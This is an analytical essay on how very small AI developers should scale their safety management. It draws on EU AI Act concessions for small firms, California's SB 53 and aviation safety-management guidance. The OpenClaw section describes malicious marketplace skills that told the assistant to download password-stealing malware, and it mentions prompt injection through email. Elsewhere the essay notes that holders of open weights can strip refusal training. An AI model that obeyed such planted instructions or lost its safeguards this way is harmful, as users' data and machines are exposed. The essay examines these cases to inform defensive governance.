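A provider must draw up technical documentation before it sells a high-risk system. SMEs and small mid-caps may give the required information on a simplified form that the Commission must create. Any outside body that assesses the product must accept this form. This may be the most practical of the concessions, because a founder can use the form to check when the document is finished. The form must still cover every required item, and the Omnibus gives no date for its creation.

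The maximum fine for an SME is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of its worldwide turnover, while for a large company it is the higher of the two. The SME rule dates from the original Act. INNOQ's *Article 99* summarizes the maximums as €35 million or 7% for a prohibited practice, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities false information.

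The difference is very large for the smallest companies. A three-person company with a turnover of €600,000 could be fined at most €42,000, €18,000 or €6,000, depending on the kind of breach. Read literally, the percentage rule sets a maximum fine of zero for a start-up with no turnover in the previous year. National authorities must also consider a small company's economic viability when they set penalties.

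An €18,000 limit on the fine protects a founder from ruin over a missing document, but it also makes the fine a weak deterrent for a product that might wrongly reject thousands of job applicants. Taking the product off the market would hurt the company more. A provider of any size that has reason to believe its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

### What a three-person provider must still do

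Suppose three people sell a tool that ranks job applicants for employers. The founder holds every safety role, two engineers do most of the development, and the tool runs on another company's language model. The table lists the main duties that would apply to them from December 2027, taken from Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text.

| Duty | What the company has to do | Relief for size |
|---|---|---|
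| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify and assess foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep the assessment up to date | None |
| Data (Article 10) | Use relevant and representative data, and examine it for bias | None |
| Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18) | Write it before sale, update it, and keep it for ten years after the launch | Simplified form |
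| Logs (Articles 12 and 19) | Build in automatic records, and keep those under its control for at least six months | None |
| Instructions (Article 13) | Tell employers what the tool is for, how accurate it is and where it may fail | None |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let the people in charge understand, override and stop the tool | None |
| Accuracy and security (Article 15) | Achieve a suitable level of accuracy, and protect the tool from errors and attacks | None |
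| Quality management (Article 17) | Put the thirteen aspects in writing | Proportionate detail; some elements simplified |
| Approval steps (Articles 43 and 47 to 49) | Assess conformity, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark and register the tool | None |
| After the sale (Articles 20, 72 and 73) | Monitor the tool, report serious incidents and correct faults | None |

The company must also make the tool accessible to disabled people and, if an authority asks with good reason, show that it complies. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

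The rules on testing could be useful to a founder who judges her own work. The company must test the tool before release against measures and thresholds it has already defined. The founder might decide that changing only the name on a CV should alter the ranking in at most one case in a hundred. If the result is three in a hundred, she can still lower the standard, but only by changing a written threshold after seeing the result. A later reader could notice the change if the company kept the original version.

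The data duty is harder to apply to this company. If a provider develops a system without techniques that involve training a model, the data rules cover only its test data. It is unclear whether this limit applies to a company that trained nothing itself but relies on a model someone else trained. A cautious founder would at least document the test data and ask the supplier about the rest.

The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. A large supplier may still offer only standard terms, but the founder can now point to a legal duty when those terms leave out something she needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt.

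A company that develops a recruitment tool carries out the conformity assessment itself. Outside assessors currently assess only biometric systems among the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately from regulated products. The founder can therefore write the risk assessment, decide that the remaining risk is acceptable and sign the declaration. Aviation guidance for very small companies recommends a yearly audit by an independent person, but Article 17 does not specifically require one.

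The Act does require a second person in one narrow situation, when an organisation uses a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must then separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it. This duty falls on the user of the system, and small organisations are not exempt. There is an exception for police, migration, border and asylum work where the law considers the double check disproportionate. Lawmakers were evidently willing to require a second person when a single mistake could have grave consequences, but they did so only for individual matches, not for a developer's decision to release a system.

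### Later deadlines and an incentive to launch early

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for companies of every size. For listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products such as toys and medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

A small provider may gain more from the delay than a large one if the standards and forms are published in the meantime. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring products after sale. If it publishes on that date, a recruitment company will have only three months to use the template before the duties begin.

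Systems already on the market before the relevant date are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. Once one unit has been lawfully sold, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. This gives a three-person company a good reason to launch in November 2027, but it also discourages useful design changes afterwards. Replacing the language model under the tool might well count as a significant change, even if the new model were safer. The founder would then have to meet all the high-risk duties just as she was trying to improve the product. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

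Some other duties apply sooner. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A two-person company must also meet this standard, though what counts as reasonable depends on the system. The European Union mentions filters, refusal training and a way for people to report abuse as safeguards. By the same date, providers whose generators were on sale before August 2026 must mark the output as artificial.

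Small companies can get help from regulatory sandboxes, in which a developer tests a product under an authority's supervision before release. Each member state must have one running by 2 August 2027, either alone or jointly with other member states. The EU's AI Office may also set one up, with priority for SMEs and small mid-caps, but only for systems it supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, or which belong to a very large online platform. The three-person recruitment company would normally need a national sandbox.

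### Concessions in the code of practice

The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models includes a safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, for models the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. Under the chapter, SMEs and small mid-caps should have simpler ways to comply and may be excused from some reporting commitments. They can also ask the AI Office for help. They must still assess the model's risks and keep them at an acceptable level.

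Few four-person companies could afford to train such a model, so the concession probably matters more to well-funded start-ups with several dozen staff. A developer that only uses one of these models has no commitments under the chapter. Signing a code is also less valuable than following an official standard because, under the Omnibus, the codes have limited legal effect and authorities do not presume that a signatory complies with the law.

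### Revenue limits in American states

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the AI models trained with the most computing power. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, send the state summaries of their risk assessments and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. New York set the same revenue threshold when it amended its RAISE Act in 2026.

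A developer below the limit in California has fewer duties if it has trained a model of this kind. It must publish basic information about each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within fifteen days, and not make false statements about catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who assess such risks if they report a serious danger. A company that pays for access to another company's model has no duties as a developer under SB 53, however much it earns.

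California's revenue limit lightens the duties of some companies that are not small by usual standards. A laboratory with 800 staff and $400 million in revenue falls below the limit, though the EU would treat it as a large enterprise. California's law does not cover the three-person recruitment company at all, because lawmakers were concerned with catastrophic risks from powerful models. The EU regulates that company because of how its tool affects applicants.

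In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot override those laws by itself. That would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

### Automated driving makes no allowance for a small company

Rules on automated driving set duties according to the vehicle. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane, requires the manufacturer to run a safety management system, demonstrate it to the approval authority, and arrange regular independent audits of its processes. The newer UN regulation on automated driving systems extends the requirement for a safety management system to a much wider range of vehicles.

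Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes one organisation answerable for how a self-driving vehicle behaves. That organisation must be of good repute, have sufficient financial standing and be able to meet its obligations competently. The Act leaves much of the detail to regulations.

Neither approach has a lighter tier based on headcount or revenue. A three-person company with little capital would struggle to pass the British test of financial standing, because it would have to show that it could pay for a recall or keep monitoring its vehicles for years. That may be sensible for vehicles, which can kill pedestrians. Applied to all AI, the test would keep out thousands of companies whose products could not do comparable harm. The British example is therefore a better argument for strict duties on dangerous products than for strict duties on every company.

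### Too little relief, or too little protection

The Omnibus has drawn criticism from opposite directions. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, writing on the *Verfassungsblog*, thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly gained time.

For the smallest companies, a comparison of the main concessions before and after the amendment largely bears her out:

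| Relief | Before July 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management in proportion to size | Providers of every size | Providers of every size, with SMEs and small mid-caps mentioned by name |
| Simplified quality management elements | Microenterprises | All SMEs |
| Simplified technical documentation | SMEs | SMEs and small mid-caps |
| Lower fine ceilings | SMEs | SMEs, and small mid-caps except for prohibited practices |

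The three-person company qualified for all four before the amendment. It gained the postponement, a shorter database entry and somewhat better terms with its suppliers, but no new relief based on its size. A company of fifty, however, can now use Article 63.

The EU could have gone further by removing the duty to test a recruitment tool for bias. That would save the founder work, but it would leave applicants less protected. An applicant who loses a job to a faulty ranking is harmed just as much when the developer has only two colleagues. A small provider has better reason to complain that the promised form and guidelines do not yet exist. Supplying them would cut its work without removing any safeguard.

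In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) fear that simplification has already weakened protection. They object to the removal of machinery from the AI Act's main high-risk regime, but do not discuss the concessions to small companies. They imagine a forklift truck whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The emergency brake does not engage and the driver stops just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault.

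The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the separate law on machinery, and these are due to apply by 2 August 2028. That is also the new date for AI in other regulated products, so machinery will fall behind only if the Commission is late or the new requirements are weaker. Ståhl and Romani describe the old duties as no longer applying, but those duties had not yet begun to apply. The loss compared with the original timetable is therefore certainty about the rules and a year of protection. They are right that technical standards cannot fill the gap on their own, because a standard can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one. Because of the uncertainty, a three-person company that makes braking software for forklifts has to decide now what the truck should record, before it knows what the law will require.

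## Scaling the system to the hazard instead of the headcount

Most of the relief that AI law gives small companies depends on their number of staff or their revenue. An opposing view is that a company's safety management system should be scaled to the work it does. CASA's *SMS 7 Scaling for size and complexity* (2022) tells aviation operators to scale their systems to the inherent risk of their activities as well as to their size. It warns that a company with one or two aircraft and a handful of staff can still have a complex operation.

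### Two small operators with very different systems

CASA illustrates the point with two invented companies in its 2026 guide to the sample manuals. One has six people: a chief executive, a head of flying operations, a head of training who is also the safety manager, and three pilots. They fly a 48-year-old turboprop and a ten-seat jet from two bases in the far north of Australia. Customers book at short notice for flights to remote islands, Indonesia and Papua New Guinea, mostly to airports with no maintenance or safety services.

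The other company has five people, and its chief executive is also the safety manager. It flies two single-engine helicopters from one base in the south, on short scenic trips along fixed routes, in daylight and good visibility. Both companies are "micro-operators" under Australian rules, but CASA would expect their systems to look quite different:

| Component | Island operator | Scenic operator |
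|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Detailed objectives, reviewed often; emergency information for each base, covering remote and foreign airports | Simple, general objectives; an emergency plan for the local area |
| Safety risk management | Online reporting that alerts a manager; a long hazard log; a detailed procedure for deciding which risks are acceptable | A paper form; a short log of local hazards; simple decisions |
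| Safety assurance | Indicators for both the flying and the SMS; frequent management reviews; an audit that covers both bases; close control of many contractors | A few indicators, mostly of the SMS; perhaps one review a year; an audit of one base; few suppliers |
| Safety promotion | Similar training, with extra material for each base; a way to reach crews who are travelling | Similar training; safety talks in the hangar |

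The differences mostly have practical causes. A paper form works when everybody walks past the same box, but a pilot stranded on an island needs to report online. The scenic company repeats the same flight all year, so it can soon list most of its hazards. The island company keeps landing at unfamiliar airports, so it needs a procedure for new risks. Training differs least, because people in both companies have to learn the system.

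The example shows what a regulator considers sensible, but it isn't evidence that the heavier system prevents accidents. The two companies differ in so many ways that nobody could tell which difference matters most.

### What four people can build on someone else's model

An airline has to buy aircraft and hire crews to carry ten times as many passengers, so its headcount rises with its hazards. But a software company can grow from a hundred users to a hundred thousand without hiring anyone. It can rent a model from a large laboratory or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, run and modify.

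Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, used an index that combines many benchmarks to measure how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones between January and May 2026. On average, the best open-weight model matched the best closed model of four months earlier. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the closed one was not significantly better. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag was six months.

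Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones, and closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. By that estimate, the gap would be seven or eight months rather than four, although poor hosting may have lowered some of the open models' scores on private benchmarks.

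In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan.

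Even when open models lag closed ones by only a few months, the difference in ability can be large. Two closed models made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI does not claim that open models will repeat them. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. In a joint test by the two institutes, Kimi K3, a newer open model, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A later estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

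Four people therefore cannot match the leading laboratories, but they can use much of the capability those laboratories offered less than a year earlier. Price is not much of an obstacle. AISI estimates that one run of its simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, against about $85 with the closed models used for comparison.

A developer who hosts an open-weight model also takes over safety work that the supplier of a closed model would do. AISI points out that suppliers can monitor use, ban users and withdraw a model only while they control access to it. It adds that people with the weights can often remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The benefit to the developer is that no supplier can change the model without warning.

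### Why computing thresholds miss most small developers

Some AI laws already use the number of operations (single calculations such as additions) that went into training a model to decide which models need the strictest safety work, regardless of the developer's headcount. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on criteria that include reach, such as having at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training.

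Four people seldom have the money to train a model with 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. As a rough estimate, an H100-type data-centre chip running at about 40% of its top speed performs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million, before salaries and failed experiments.

A company that modifies somebody else's model has a separate test. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in 2025, it becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Epoch estimates that Alibaba used 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train one version of its open-weight model Qwen3, so the limit for that model would be 1.6 × 10²⁴. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or part of a word). The model has 22 billion active parameters,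 so fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens, roughly a thousand books, would take

6 × (22 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The developer would have to repeat this about 120,000 times to reach the limit. A company that only writes instructions for a rented model and connects it to other software does no training.

Heavy retraining of a small model is the most likely exception. A third of the computing power used to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b would cost around $250,000 on the same assumptions, which a well-funded start-up could afford. The start-up's new duties would generally cover only the modification.

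Computing power is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Epoch estimates that training the original GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about twice the EU threshold, and the model scores 126 on Epoch's index. The open-weight Kimi K2.5, released almost three years later, took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, but scores higher, at 148. Computing power also doesn't indicate whether a product built on the model can spend money or delete files, so a very small developer needs another way to decide how much safety work to do.

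### OpenClaw's first months

OpenClaw shows how quickly a small project's hazards can grow. It is a free personal assistant that people instruct through a chat app, and it uses a language model of their choice to read files, run commands and send messages. The programmer Peter Steinberger released it under another name in November 2025 and led the project, though other people helped maintain it. He had not trained the models it used, so the computing thresholds did not apply to him. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that the project gained more than 200,000 stars (public bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks of its relaunch in January 2026.

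Users can extend the assistant with "skills", packages of instructions and code that anybody could publish on the project's marketplace, ClawHub. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that between 27 January and 1 February, researchers found more than 230 harmful skills on ClawHub and GitHub, posing as tools such as cryptocurrency traders. One account published more than 300, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. Many looked clean but contained instructions for the assistant to download malware.

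Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 security advisories, or formal reports of flaws, for OpenClaw itself between 31 January and 15 April, more than six a day. In the last twelve days of February, 150 arrived while the maintainers were still adding fixes for an earlier batch of 73. The count depends on how many people were looking as well as how many flaws there were, and it does not measure harm to users. *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed classification of AI agents, cites reports of about 500,000 installations exposed to the internet, more than 15,000 of them with known flaws that would let an attacker run commands remotely.

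In February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, would check every skill on ClawHub (The Hacker News, *Malicious ClawHub Skills*, 2026). ClawHub now approves skills that the scan finds harmless, adds warnings to suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and rescans everything daily. Steinberger also brought in a security specialist, Jamieson O'Reilly, as an adviser. The two promised to publish a threat model, details of a full code audit and a formal process for reporting flaws. They admitted that the scan would not catch everything, since a skill can contain harmful instructions written in ordinary language.

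These measures were sensible, and the project was frank about their limits, but they came after strangers could already publish skills that ran with access to a user's data. A short risk assessment before the marketplace opened could have covered who would be able to publish and what a skill could access.

Some of the problems were also too fundamental for a scanner to fix. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) examined 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* and found that the same kind of failure recurred where the system had to decide what to trust. Suwansathit and colleagues trace this to a design in which each part made its own decisions about trust, so repairing one part did little against attacks that combined several. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, still did not automatically run untrusted code in a sandbox,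 an area sealed off from the rest of the computer.

### Self-assessment and the supplier's responsibility

An authority can check a headcount rule by counting employees. A hazard rating, by contrast, is a judgement, and whoever makes it has the same conflict of interest as a founder deciding that her product is not high-risk under the AI Act. They may also make an honest mistake. CASA's scaling booklet tells confident managers of small companies that it is always preferable to have a second person check their assumptions. A new product's reach is also hard to predict. Steinberger could hardly have known in November how many people would be using his assistant by February.

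Much of a rating can rest on facts, though. A developer can count users, list the product's permissions and find out whether a bank can recall a payment, and an outsider can check the answers. Other questions, such as how much harm a wrong dose could do to a patient, need expertise that the developer may lack. For these, it is safest to assume the worse answer until someone qualified has reviewed it. CASA also advises small companies with little data to study individual events closely and exchange information with similar operators. These steps do not make self-assessment reliable, but they make a convenient answer easier to spot. Scaling by headcount avoids the problems of self-assessment only because it ignores the hazard.

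There is a good argument for making the company that trained a model responsible for the model's general faults. That company knows the model best, has the staff to test it and can correct a fault for every customer at once, while thousands of small developers would only repeat one another's tests. Some people would also make it responsible for what each product does with the model, but the argument is weaker there because the company does not know which databases the product can access.

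OpenClaw's flaws were mostly of the second kind. Suwansathit and colleagues placed only two of the 470 advisories at the connection to the model supplier and eleven in the material the model reads. More than half concerned the parts of OpenClaw that receive messages and pass them on. A model harder to manipulate might still have blocked some attacks, so these figures probably understate how much the supplier matters.

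The supplier of an open-weight model has even less control, because it cannot withdraw copies people have downloaded. Government oversight of these suppliers is also patchy. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House framework for cyber risk reviews covers certain closed models but apparently no open ones so far.

In aviation, CASA holds a company responsible for the safety of its contractors' services, whatever the company's size. A four-person company has little say over a large AI laboratory's terms, but it can test the product itself, change supplier or give the model less access. It seems fair to hold the company responsible for those choices and the supplier responsible for the model.

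### A short sizing procedure

A very small developer can size its safety management system by rating its product on five features: reach, dependence on suppliers, autonomy, access and reversibility. Reach corresponds to passenger numbers in CASA's list of complexity factors, and dependence on suppliers corresponds to contracted work. OpenClaw's troubles show why autonomy and access matter, and open-weight models show why reversibility matters. The cut-offs below are untested judgements.

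| Feature | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Under 100 users, all of whom the developer can contact | Up to 10,000 users | More than 10,000, or copies that the developer cannot trace |
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | A person approves risky actions | The product acts without approval |
| Access | Only what the user types | Private data, or changes to one system | Money, passwords, health records or commands on a computer |
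| Reversibility | The user can undo a mistake | The developer can repair it with some work | Nobody can undo it, as with leaked data |
| Dependence | A fixed model version, and a supplier who watches for misuse | A model that the supplier may change, or open weights that the developer hosts | Strangers can add tools or instructions |

The developer then takes four steps:

1. Rate each feature, write down the facts behind the rating, and choose the higher level when in doubt.
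2. Count the high ratings. A product with none needs a light system, one with a single high rating needs a medium system, and one with two or more needs a heavy system. Low ratings do not cancel high ones.
3. Set the work to match. A light system can resemble the scenic operator's, with a reporting address, a short hazard log and a yearly review. A medium system adds a review every three months and tests before each change. A heavy system also needs reports that alert somebody at once, monthly reviews and an outside check before major releases.
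4. Repeat the rating whenever the number of users grows tenfold, the product gains a new permission or the model changes.

OpenClaw in January 2026 would have rated high on all five features. A tool that uses a fixed version of a rented model to summarise a local chess club's minutes would probably have no high ratings.

Two people who run an agent that pays invoices for a single client have very little reach, but they would still need a heavy system because the agent can spend money without approval and the client may never get it back. They could instead change the product so that the agent only drafts payments and the client sends them. That would remove the high ratings and may well cost less than a heavy system.

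## Whether one person can hold every safety role

A hazard rating shows a very small developer how much safety work its product needs, but not how many people must share that work. Aviation regulators let one person do nearly all of it in a small enough company. Rules in some other fields are stricter about combining certain jobs. Research on how well people catch their own mistakes helps show which combinations matter.

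### Seven roles and the pairs that conflict

An AI developer needs somebody to fill seven safety roles, even if nobody has the title.

| Role | Job in an AI company |
|---|---|
| Accountable executive | Decides whether to release the product, pays for fixes and can switch it off |
| Safety manager | Keeps the hazard log, arranges risk assessments and tells the executive what they show |
| Risk owner | Runs the work that creates a hazard and keeps its controls in place |
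| Evaluator | Tests the product against limits set before release |
| Incident lead | Takes charge when the product is causing harm |
| Auditor | Checks whether the company follows its own system and whether the system works |
| Report receiver | Takes hazard reports from staff, users and contractors, and protects the people who make them |

One person can hold most pairs of roles with little trouble. An incident lead can act faster if she is also the executive with authority to switch the product off. CASA would generally let only the chief executive and the safety manager read confidential reports, so the safety manager is a natural choice to receive them. The pairs in the next table conflict because doing one job well makes it harder to do the other honestly. The ratings in the table are judgements.

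| Roles held together | Why they conflict | How serious |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor and any other role | She would be checking her own work | High |
| Risk owner and evaluator | A builder tests for the failures she has already thought of, and a failed test means more work for her | High |
| Accountable executive and evaluator | A failed test delays a release that the company may need for its income | High |
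| Accountable executive and safety manager | The person who should ask for time and money would also have to give them up | Medium |
| Risk owner and safety manager | She would rate the hazards of her own work | Medium |
| Accountable executive and report receiver | An employee may want to report the person who reads the reports | Medium |
| Risk owner and incident lead | Knowing the system helps in the emergency, but afterwards she would investigate her own mistake | Low, then high |

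SM ICG, the international regulators' group that wrote the guidance for small companies, is firm that the safety manager should be separate from the risk owner. Its 2022 paper, *The Safety Manager's Role in Safety Management Systems*, lists "Be the owner of the risks" among the things a safety manager should not do. The managers who run the flying or the maintenance should own those risks, because they see the hazards first and can change the work. The safety manager helps them and makes sure that the right problems reach the accountable executive, who then decides which risks the company will accept.

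Yet SM ICG also accepts that a person operating alone can identify hazards, assess risks and monitor controls with a simple logbook. It asks companies whose safety manager has several jobs to make that role as independent as is realistic. ECAST, a European aviation safety partnership, took the same position earlier in *Organisational Structures* (2008). It wants the people who run the SMS to be independent of operations "wherever feasible", but allows one part-time person to do the job in a company of twenty or fewer. Neither group explains how much safety a company loses when independence isn't feasible.

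### What a company gains by combining roles

A founder who holds every role can decide quickly. If a customer reports that an agent is emailing strangers, she can switch it off within minutes, without persuading a manager or waiting for a committee. According to SM ICG, regulators' inspections have found that some safety managers have too little power in their companies and others do not understand what a safety management system is for. A founder avoids the first problem but may still have the second.

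The person who holds every safety role probably knows the whole product. In a larger company, whoever investigates a failure may need days to learn how the parts fit together. FAA's *AC 120-92D* (2024), the American aviation regulator's guidance on safety management systems, tells lone operators that they know exactly how their organisation works. It says that with a documented process they should be able to investigate their own incidents and reach relevant conclusions, provided that they "remain objective". Remaining objective is hard for someone who may have caused the incident.

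The most practical argument for letting one person hold every safety role is that the alternative is often no safety work at all. A three-person company that has to wait until it can hire an independent safety manager may release several products first. A separate department also doesn't guarantee that the work gets done. When ECAST surveyed nine European airlines in 2008, eight had a safety department and seven said that theirs was independent of operations. Three claimed to have a risk management programme, but ECAST judged that none of the nine had a fully working one. Several also had no formal way for the department to communicate with the executive responsible for safety. The survey is too small and old to represent the industry, and SMS rules were still new, but it shows that a company can have an independent safety department and still lack a fully working risk management programme.

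### Changing hats in Australia and the United States

Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, normally bars a chief executive from also being the safety manager, which is the combination founders of small AI companies use most. It also bars the head of flying operations. Both may hold the role only in unforeseen circumstances or with specific approval. The head of training and checking may be the safety manager without meeting those conditions. CASA evidently accepts a safety manager having a second job, but restricts people who control the money or the flights from taking the role.

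An exemption lifts this ban for micro-operators. CASA (2024), a legal instrument last amended in April 2026, requires a micro-operator to have no more than ten safety-critical staff and to be exempt from the duty to analyse flight data systematically, which applies to operators of larger aircraft. The exemption therefore depends on hazard as well as headcount. The limit of ten covers only direct employees who are available for safety-critical duties or likely to perform them at least twice in 90 days, so a company that relies on freelance pilots could have more than ten people flying for it and still qualify. A parallel instrument, CASA (2026), makes the same allowance for aerial work, where the head of operations takes the place of the head of flying operations.

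The micro-operator exemption has no conditions of its own, although several other exemptions in the same instrument do. CASA's guide to the sample manuals partly makes up for this by suggesting that an independent person, from inside or outside the company, review risk assessments and plans for change, help with investigations and carry out the audits. The sample manual makes the chief executive responsible for managing role conflict, so a chief executive who is also the safety manager must manage their own conflict.

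An AI company should be careful about treating the exemption as a precedent. An Australian operator must nominate its safety manager to CASA, and CASA inspects the system afterwards. Most very small AI developers have no regulator to receive such a nomination or inspect their systems. The exemption also lapses at the end of 1 December 2027 unless CASA renews or replaces it.

The FAA describes a lone operator as "changing hats" between roles, perhaps many times a day. That person takes on the duties that other managers would have and makes every decision about accepting risk. An FAA decision chart from November 2025 (FAA, 2025) classifies operators by whether more than one person performs safety functions, so an operator whose helper performs none apparently still counts as a sole individual.

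A developer who holds every safety role can switch between tasks, writing code in the morning and updating the hazard log in the afternoon. Her judgement changes less, because she brings the same knowledge, hopes and blind spots to both. If she never imagined that a user might paste a bank statement into her tool, scheduling a safety review will not make her think of it.

The FAA tells auditors not to audit their own work, though they may audit colleagues in the same department. It lets the owner of a small company carry out audits, and it asks a lone operator to review the records at set intervals and look for trends. This review is worth doing because ten similar log entries may reveal a pattern that no single entry did, but it covers only problems the operator noticed and wrote down.

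### Three separate failures

Role conflict, lack of time and absence are different problems, and solving one of them leaves the others in place.

Role conflict can mislead a founder who means well. Suppose she sells an agent that sorts tenants' repair requests for landlords. Her tests show that it marks one gas leak in fifty as routine, and her largest customer expects the product on Monday. She can release it without lying if she decides that the failed cases used odd wording, or that tenants would telephone about a real leak anyway. Both may be true, but she has a strong incentive to believe them and no colleague whose job is to question them. In similar examples that CASA gives from aviation, a chief executive weighs safety against money and staff, and a head of operations weighs it against the flying programme.

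Even an impartial founder would fail at the safety roles if she had no time for them. Safety work and product work tend to peak together, because the week before a release has the most code to finish and the most new hazards to assess. CASA suggests putting the expected hours for safety management on the staff roster and in the safety manager's contract. In a one-person company nobody enforces the roster, but the founder can compare the hours she planned with the dates in her hazard log. A log with no entries in the month of a major release would be a bad sign.

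Giving one person every safety role can leave no one to cover when that person is ill, on holiday or gone. Australian law does not require an operator to appoint a deputy for its safety manager, and CASA issued an exemption "for the avoidance of doubt" to settle the point. However, CASA warns that a company without an approved alternate may have to suspend operations. FAA guidance recommends trained stand-ins for holidays as well as emergencies. For a lone pilot, it suggests filing a flight plan or leaving an envelope of emergency contacts with a business at the airport, in case the aircraft does not return.

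A grounded aircraft endangers no one, but if the founder of the repairs company spends two weeks in hospital, her agent keeps sorting gas leaks while nobody reads the reports about the agent.

An outside reviewer could reduce the role conflict in this company but would not free any of the founder's time. A neighbour who could switch the system off would help only when the founder is away. A part-time safety manager from outside would add hours for safety work, but SM ICG notes that such people are often off site and take no part in daily operations.

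### Stricter rules outside aviation

The EU's code of practice for the most capable AI models divides the work more strictly. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the code's four responsibilities as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Under the code's model arrangement, a board committee oversees risk management, and the executives who run research or products own the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors those executives and must not run the activities that create the risk. Someone supported by an audit function assures the board that the process is adequate.

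The code relaxes this for small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps. A single board member can take on oversight. One executive must be responsible for support and monitoring, but the wording for smaller companies does not repeat the ban on that executive also running the risky activities, so one person can do both jobs. The board may also assess the process periodically instead of having an audit function. The code still assumes a board that supervises the executives, and no such body exists if the founder is the only director. Few very small developers fall under this chapter, so it matters to them mostly as a model.

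Its structure resembles the "three lines" that banks and other large companies use. The governance researcher Jonas Schuett applied the idea to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). Research and product teams are the first line and manage the risks they create. Risk and compliance specialists are the second line, and they advise and challenge the first. Internal audit is the third and reports to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, revised the general model in 2020. The revised model allows a company to blend the first two lines but requires internal audit to be independent of management. The institute's standards also bar auditors from giving assurance on work they were responsible for in the previous twelve months, which rules out a founder who is still running the company.

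Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues for the third line but acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the individual auditors can spot bad practice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines ways of sourcing auditors that balance independence against the need to protect confidential information. Both papers address leading developers, but capture is likely to be worse in a company of four, where an engineer who audits the founder's decisions may also have to ask her for a pay rise. For a very small company, choosing how to source auditors mostly means deciding which outsider to trust.

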